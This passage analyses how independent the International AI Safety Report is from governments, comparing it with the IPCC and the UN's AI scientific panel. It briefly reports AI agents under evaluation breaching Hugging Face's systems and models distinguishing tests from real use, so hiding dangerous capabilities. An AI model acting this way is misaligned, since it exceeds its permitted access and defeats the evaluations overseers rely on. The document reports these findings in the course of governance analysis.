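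The closest IPCC equivalent of the Report is the technical paper. Governments and experts review a technical paper, but governments do not approve or accept it. The authors finalize it in consultation with the IPCC's elected bureau, and a footnote can record differing views from the final government review. This is much like the Panel's position under the 2024 rules, and may be one of the IPCC practices that the UK government had in mind when it called its principles "inspired by" the IPCC. The Report's reviewers have more control over footnotes, because the 2024 rules let the Panel member decide whether one is necessary, while the bureau makes that decision for technical papers.

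The Report could not have followed the full IPCC process on its original schedule. The IPCC's two main review rounds alone take at least 14 weeks, almost as long as the Panel had for the whole interim report. At the IPCC's usual pace, an assessment that began at the Bletchley summit would appear between late 2028 and late 2030.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, and no country can have more than two. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, taking account of nominations from governments, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

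Bengio has much less formal power on the UN panel than in the Report. The members elected him co-chair, he did not choose them, and no published rule gives either co-chair the final say on the text. Several of his fellow members have also been involved in the Report. Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee to the Report's Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the Report, and Hoda Heidari helped to write its January 2025 edition. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Report's Panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

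Governments excluded military uses of AI from the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they asked it for one annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, an article from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In its first report, the panel offered to take on new tasks set by member states, so governments can influence what it studies.

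Member states do not appear to approve what the UN panel writes. The FAQ states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This ends an answer about the secretariat, so it might refer only to UN staff, not member states. But the preliminary report makes the panel responsible for both "the content and publication", and the report's account of the process mentions no government review. Each panel member has also promised not to accept instructions from any government.

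Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it was unclear whether governments could filter the UN panel's publications as they do the IPCC's summary. They asked the panel to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree and what counts as consensus. One of these critics, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

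The uncertainty goes back to the negotiations over the UN panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's leaders to work out its rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC governments decide the rules themselves.

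The table compares the three arrangements, using the 2024 rules for the Report.

| | The Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope | Chair, advised by the Panel | Governments | Its members, within limits set by the General Assembly |
| Who chooses the authors | Chair | Elected bureau, partly from governments' lists | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
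| Governments' part in the review | Nominees comment on drafts | Governments comment on the second draft and the summary | None on record |
| Who settles the wording | Chair | Authors for chapters, governments for the summary | Members, by broad consensus |
| Comments and replies published | No | Yes | None so far |
| Time taken | About a year for the 2026 edition | Five to seven years for an assessment | About four months for the preliminary report |

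The UN panel has worked quickly without government approval. Ressa told a UN press briefing on 1 July 2026 that the members had written their first report in about a month and a half. On 21 September they released a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes the traditional approach to safeguards as "unravelling". If delegates from nearly 200 governments had needed to approve the text, they would probably have argued over that word for some time.

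But scientists can weaken a text even when governments aren't involved. Ressa explained at the July briefing that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and called the result "the minimum we all agree on". She presented this as a strength, since it meant the real danger could only be greater than the report suggested. Tucker and colleagues saw a consensus that hid the disagreements the UN panel was supposed to document. A chair with the final say can avoid this problem by keeping a contested finding and saying who disputes it.

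### What governments gain and lose by approving a text

The main argument for government approval is political. Approval creates no legal duty to act, but a government that has agreed to a sentence in front of all the others can hardly call it wrong in the next negotiation. Pouget and colleagues argue that the talks are also valuable because officials learn the science and get to know the people they will later bargain with. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore the findings of scientists who work in complete isolation from governments.

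The drawbacks of sharing the final say with governments are delay and weaker wording. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about the effects of climate change for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues expect this danger to be greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, such as in estimating how likely a future scenario is. Much of the Report concerns such questions, including what AI will be able to do by 2030 and whether people could lose control of it. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* adds that AI requires a faster reporting process than traditional scientific panels have developed.

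Because Bengio, as chair, doesn't share the final say with governments, he could respond to OpenAI's o3 model within weeks, and no government could make him tone down what he wrote. But no government has to stand by it either, and one that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of Bengio and the people he appointed.

Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports, an idea that came out of a workshop Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. The UN would publish a broad assessment every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A group of independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year and would have editorial control. Policymakers would have a small role in the annual report, such as endorsing the questions it should cover. The UN assessment would draw on the annual report, but each could be published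 on its own schedule.

Current arrangements resemble only half of this plan. The Report still serves as the fast, independent assessment, although its Chair can change the scope without governments' endorsement. But the UN also created a body of independent scientists, which Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that a scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The September brief is hardly diluted, but their worry about legitimacy looks better founded, since no body now asks governments to agree to a scientific text on AI risks.

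Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a single body meant to combine speed with government approval. Trager also co-wrote the two-track paper. Under the proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to government or industry would write an annual report. A council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly, would then review it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but each amendment to the text would need a two-thirds vote. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but could approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

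At least 27 of the 40 governments would have to support a change, or the experts' wording would stand. This is the main difference from the IPCC, where governments work by consensus and a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence. Morse and colleagues chose a voting rule because they wanted a report every year. They compared the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a country object to one paragraph without blocking the rest.

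The plan has two weaknesses. Twenty-seven governments could outvote the experts on a question of fact, and 14 could block approval of the whole report. The first is less serious than it sounds, because the experts' working groups would already have published their own reports, and readers could compare those with the final version to see where politics had changed a finding. The second has no similar remedy, although the working groups' reports would remain public.

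The General Assembly did not adopt the council or the voting rule when it set up the UN panel four months later. Such rules would have given the United States other options when it refused to sign the Report in February 2026. Under a strict consensus rule, it could have delayed the edition until the other governments met its objections. Under a two-thirds rule among the Report's 30 countries, it would have needed 19 others to change a sentence, and could have added a footnote if it failed. Instead, Bengio used his authority as Chair to publish the edition before the summit in India, and the US government never had to say what it objected to.

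## Whether the report is independent of the governments that reviewed it

The United States could not stop the 2026 edition by refusing to sign it, which is probably the best evidence that governments don't control the Report. But the organisers have claimed more, telling readers at different times that the scientists had complete independence and that no government influenced the content.

Independence could be judged by who writes the text, who decides the wording, who pays for and hosts the work, or whether governments' comments change anything. A report can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments decide the wording of the summaries. One government pays for and hosts the work on the International AI Safety Report, but no government has a vote on any sentence.

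### The claims and the disclaimers

| Wording | Who used it | Date | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complete independence" | Bengio, in two forewords | May 2024, January 2025 | The scientists writing the Report |
| "collectively had full discretion over its content" | Bengio and colleagues | May 2024, January 2025 | The experts writing the Report, led by the Chair |
| "no industry or government influence over the content" | UK government | January 2025 | The text |
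| "jointly had full discretion over its content" | Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | The writing team, led by the Chair |
| "collectively had full discretion" | Bengio and colleagues, in the online abstract | February 2026 | Apparently all of the 100 or more contributors |

Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence, but he didn't quote the agreement, and no text of it appears to be public. The nearest public document is the UK government's 2024 rules. Their 33 paragraphs call for objectivity, impartiality and neutrality on policy but don't contain the word "independent". Readers have to infer independence from the powers the rules give the Chair.

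The foreword to the 2026 edition omits the sentence about complete independence, along with the thanks to the UK government that came just before it. Bengio has not explained why. Most of the new foreword describes changes in format and scope, so the omission may mean nothing. The remaining claim, about the writing team's discretion, is narrower and easier to defend.

The abstract posted online with the same edition is worded much more loosely. Bengio and colleagues first mention the governments' nominees and the more than 100 experts who contributed, and then write that "these independent experts" had full discretion. Taken literally, this means ministry officials had discretion over the content, which is nearly the opposite of what the edition itself claims. The wording is almost certainly careless, but people who find the Report by searching for research papers are likely to read the abstract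 first.

The disclaimers have also changed, from stating that the report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, the contributors or the supporting governments to stating that it "does not necessarily represent" them. The 2026 wording is more accurate about Bengio and the writers, but it separates the text less firmly from the governments' views.

Neither version of the disclaimer is good evidence that the report is independent. A disclaimer protects a government from having the text quoted against it, and a ministry could include one in a study even if it had dictated every word.

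### Who writes the text

Bengio chooses the writers, with advice from the Secretariat. For the interim report, Mila sought people with a PhD, or close to one, to draft a section of one to ten pages (*Call for applications*). The work was paid and expected to take one or two weeks in March 2024. Mila excluded employees of commercial companies. It had no such rule for government employees, but applicants needed links to a leading academic programme or a civil society organisation, which would have ruled out most officials.

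No writer of either full edition listed a government department as an employer, although one writer in 2026 came from a research funder that the UK government had set up. The claim of independence is therefore largely sound as far as authorship is concerned.

The report's independence is less secure in the choice of its leader, because a British minister appoints Bengio, who appoints the writers. *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice published on 23 April by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls his post a "direct Ministerial Appointment", which UK ministers can make without an open competition. According to the notice, the Secretary of State had agreed to extend Bengio's term by 12 months so that he could deliver the 2026 edition. The UK government had earlier said that it agreed his continuation for 2025 with the participating countries.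 Both accounts may be true if the other countries consented and the minister then made the formal decision.

The chair's post comes up for renewal after each edition, which gives the chair some reason to avoid displeasing the minister. Bengio probably has less reason than most, because he was already one of the best-known scientists in the field, he runs his own research organisation, and dropping him over a finding would have embarrassed the UK. A less famous successor would be in a weaker position under the same arrangement.

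In the UK government's press release of February 2024, Bengio said of the report that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing", which suggests a larger government role than any critic has alleged. Fifteen weeks later, in the interim report, he welcomed the scientists' complete independence. The two statements are compatible only if "a hand in its writing" means commenting on drafts.

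The statements probably differ because Bengio was introducing the Panel in February and wanted governments to feel that the project was partly theirs, whereas in May he was presenting scientific findings and wanted readers to trust them. The online abstract for the 2026 edition has the same problem, because it uses one phrase for both the international participation and the scientists' freedom.

### Who decides the wording

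The evidence for the report's independence is strongest with respect to the governments that reviewed it. The 2024 rules give the Chair the final decision and give governments no veto. In February 2026, Bengio published the report without the support of the United States, where most leading AI developers are based.

The rules' organisational paragraphs formally covered only the first two publications, so DSIT's notice is useful as an official description of the Chair's job for 2026. DSIT lists the Chair's duties as determining the final scope, selecting the writers and senior advisers, managing the drafting, reviewing the Report and convening the Panel. It does not mention the final decision on wording, which the 2024 rules included, probably because the list is only a summary in a contract notice. The 2026 edition still assigns ultimate responsibility to Bengio and discretion to his team.

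The American case is also only a partial test of the claim. It shows that a government could not prevent publication by withholding its name, but the US was not paying for the Report or supplying its staff. A dispute with the UK, which does both, would be a better test, but there is no public record of one. The UK may never have objected to a finding, or it may have settled any objection privately through the Secretariat, where its staff outnumber Mila's.

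Governments limited the writing team's discretion before the team existed. The UK's statement at the Bletchley summit ruled out policy recommendations, and the 2024 rules repeated the ban. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The team may describe this evidence but may not say whether governments should still allow companies to release models based on such tests.

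The ban on recommendations probably protects the writers more than it restricts them. Governments would fight hardest over recommendations, because those would tell them what to do. The IPCC and the UN's scientific panel on AI work under similar limits. But "full discretion over its content" still overstates the writers' freedom, because they could not have added a chapter of advice.

Bengio gives his advice outside the Report. Before the launch of the 2026 edition, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he also argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. A sceptical reader might worry more about Bengio's opinions entering the Report than about governments' opinions, since he has the final say.

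### Who pays for the work, hosts it and owns it

The UK government pays Mila to hire the writers. It awarded Mila contracts of £200,000 for the first report and £720,000 for the 2026 edition, both without competition. The later contract ran until 31 March 2026, eight weeks after publication.

The UK government signed the first contract on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out, although the contract's description includes an interim publication. Mila had promised to pay section writers for work in March. Either the contract covered that work retroactively or the money came from somewhere else.

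For the second contract, DSIT said that Mila would find, employ and pay the specialists who wrote the content, as well as designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. The £720,000 had to cover all of these people, so the 33 writers must have received less than £22,000 each on average. DSIT's award notice of 19 May 2025 does not break the sum down, and there seems to be no public record of what individual writers, senior advisers or Bengio received. The cost of the nine AI Security Institute staff in the Secretariat is not public either. A separate contract for translating the edition, listed on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), was worth £62,820.

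DSIT had a good reason to pay the writers indirectly. It considered it essential that they were accountable to Bengio "as Chair", and it argued that only a contract with his own organisation would create that accountability. A writer who annoyed a British official would therefore not depend on that official for payment, which is a better safeguard than a promise in a foreword.

The same arrangement sends public money to an institute founded by the Chair, who is himself a ministerial appointee. DSIT recorded that it had prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, but the notice does not include it. The contract shields the writers from officials during an edition, but the UK can still decide whether to pay for the next one, so it could punish an unwelcome finding by letting the contract lapse.

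The British state also owns the copyright in the text. The interim report is marked "Crown copyright", and both full editions are marked "Crown owned". Under UK law, Crown copyright normally covers work by government employees, but the Crown can also own the copyright in other people's work if they transfer it. "Crown owned" is therefore the better fit for a report written by a team from outside government.

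Owning the copyright gives the UK little power over a published edition, because the licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they acknowledge the source. It could matter more before publication. If the writers' contracts transfer the copyright as soon as they deliver a draft, the government could in theory refuse to release it, and the writers would need permission to publish it elsewhere. The contracts' terms are not public, and there is no sign that the UK has ever threatened to withhold a draft.

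British officials have tended to talk about the Report as theirs. In May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) listed the interim report as "Product 3" in an account of its own work, and in another text that year it wrote that "we started by launching an independent, international review". Michelle Donelan, the minister who had commissioned Bengio, said in the UK government's release for the interim report that she had been clear the report "had to reflect the enormous importance of international cooperation". This sounds like an instruction about the message, though she may have meant only that the team should be international.

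The Report has since been presented less as a British publication. The UK government has withdrawn its web page for the January 2025 edition and directs readers to a separate website for the Report, where future editions are also due to appear. The 2026 edition still gives a DSIT email address for enquiries.

Ministers from Britain and the summit host countries can also use their forewords to promote policies, which the Report's writers may not do. In the 2026 edition, India's Ashwini Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data "essential", one page before the statement that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Readers can see who signed each foreword, so they are unlikely to be confused.

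#### The host's change of policy

The UK's priorities changed while the 2026 edition was being planned. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the UK turning away from AI safety and towards the priorities of the new US administration. It cites both countries' refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. When it announced the new name, the UK government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

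Planning for the 2026 edition began that month, and bias was one of the topics Bengio dropped. The two decisions may be connected, because the institute hosts most of the Secretariat, which advises him as Chair.

The evidence for a connection is only circumstantial. Bengio's stated reason, that other assessments would cover the broader effects of AI, applies equally to privacy and the environment, which he also dropped. The edition kept a section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, neither of which is an obvious security topic. It also kept "safety" in its title, although the institute dropped the word from its name. That spring, the UK more than tripled its payment to Mila, which a government would not usually do for a project it wanted to weaken.

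In an interview with Transformer, Bengio complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could create or preserve monopolies. Yet the 2026 edition, unlike its predecessor, has no separate section on market concentration, so its scope did not simply follow the Chair's own concerns. He may have thought that the UN panel would deal with the subject better, or he may have accepted advice from the consultation. Without a record of that consultation, outsiders cannot tell whose advice that would have been.

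### Influence without control

The public evidence suggests that governments do not control the report's text, since they cannot force or block a change against the writers' wishes. It also shows that governments influence the text, because the published version differs from what the writers would have produced without their comments. The UK government's denial of any "government influence" is therefore wrong in the ordinary sense of "influence".

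The clearest admission that a nominee changed the text comes from China's nominee, Yi Zeng. In the UK government's press release for the interim report, Zeng was glad that "my major suggestions as an expert advisory panel member have been incorporated" from the beginning to the final version. Eight months later, the UK government announced that no government had influenced the next edition. Ireland's nominee also credited the team with acting on Irish comments about that edition.

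Responding to governments was part of the writers' job from the start. Mila's call for applications told section writers that they would revise their drafts "based on input from an international expert panel and others". Its criteria included "effective stakeholder management" as well as clear writing for a policy audience. Stakeholder management could just mean answering reviewers politely and on time, but it may also suggest that writers were not free to ignore them.

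Nominees may also have influenced the choice of reviewers. In the same release as Zeng, Australia's nominee, Bronwyn Fox, looked forward to Australia "elevating the voices and experience of First Nations peoples in future reports". Old Ways, New, an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy, was among the reviewers of the next edition. Bengio and colleagues separately thanked its founder, Angie Abdilla. This sequence suggests that Fox influenced the choice, though she may not have.

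Some government influence would not appear in any review comment. Under the rules, the Secretariat advises the Chair on making the Report "suitable for a policy audience". Presumably this usually means shortening sentences and cutting jargon, but it could also mean warning the Chair that a certain phrase will annoy ministers. Writers who know that officials from about thirty governments will read the draft may also soften a sentence before anyone asks them to.

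A review is meant to change the text, so influence is not bad in itself. A nominee who corrects an error about Kenya's labour market has improved the Report. Zeng is a scientist as well as China's nominee, and his suggestions may have been ones that any competent reviewer would make. Influence damages independence when the writers accept a comment that they would have rejected from an unknown specialist.

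The most important test of the report's independence is whether the writers treated governments differently from everyone else. Outsiders cannot apply this test because the comments are private. The 2024 rules make openness "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". There may be good diplomatic reasons for this exception, but it covers the exchanges that outsiders would need to see.

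The UK government could have avoided the problem by making the weaker claim that no government could require a change, which would have been consistent with both the rules and the review.

### What outsiders have concluded

Few people outside the project have examined its independence closely. Apart from Bengio, the UK government quoted 13 experts in its release for the interim report, all of whom had worked on it: seven as senior advisers, five as nominees and one as a writer. One of the advisers, Marietje Schaake, called for democratic governance based on "independent research, beyond hype". The experts' praise appears sincere, but it is not an outside assessment.

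The most careful assessment is still the one Pouget and colleagues published in August 2024, though several of them also had links to the project. They did not accuse the UK of interfering with the text, and they credited its AI Safety Institute with a "deeply knowledgeable" secretariat that would be difficult to replicate at the UN. However, they rated a network of such institutes as only "mixed" on independence, because government-funded bodies remain subject to domestic interests and political influence.

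No comparable study of the Report's independence from governments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The article in Opinio Juris is about British policy and does not allege that the policy changed the Report. Princeton called the January 2025 edition a UK government report in a news item about its own researchers, but this was not a criticism. The lack of scrutiny could mean that readers find the arrangement acceptable, or that critics have too little to examine without the comments.

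In a critique of the UN panel for Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues argued that independence also depends on "whose evidence is admitted and how its provenance is weighed". The same test applies to the Report. They were concerned about evidence from AI developers, which the Report marks with asterisks. It has no similar mark for evidence from the bodies that nominate Panel members. The 2026 edition's scenarios of future AI progress used new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, which has a seat on the Panel. Bengio disclosed this in the foreword, and there is no reason to think that it distorted the scenarios.

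### The search for a long-term home

Moving the Report to another host would be the simplest way to reduce its dependence on the UK. Under the 2024 rules, the Secretariat was to explore options for reports after 2024, and the UK has promised to provide the Secretariat only until there is a permanent home. Pouget and colleagues had already rated three possible hosts, though they described the ratings as only initial indications.

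| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of institutes now seems less robust than it once did. It had looked robust because its members were few, friendly and mostly concerned with technical work. But the British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, and the US has taken its name off the Report.

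The OECD has become the most closely involved in the project, with a seat on the Panel and a contribution to the 2026 forecasts. It produces expert reports every year. But it generally works by consensus among its 38 member states, including the United States, so an American government that refused to sign the Report could presumably also obstruct an OECD decision to adopt it. China is not a member and would be unlikely to join as an equal partner.

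Moving the Report to the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, would put the most distance between it and governments. But the council's funding often comes project by project, so it would need a donor. That donor would most likely be a government, so the Report might still depend on governments, though less than it does now.

The UN has become a more obvious candidate since Pouget and colleagues advised against choosing it. Bengio already co-chairs its scientific panel on AI. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Merging the two reports would save effort and end British control of the budget, but Bengio, or whoever followed him, would lose the final say on the wording because the UN panel works by broad consensus.

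By early December 2026, nobody had publicly announced a new host, and no contract to follow the one that ended in March appears to be public. Pouget and colleagues wanted the permanent host to have resources committed for the long term. The UK has so far paid Mila through separate contracts for the first report and the 2026 edition, so British ministers would probably need to approve new funding for another edition under the present arrangement.
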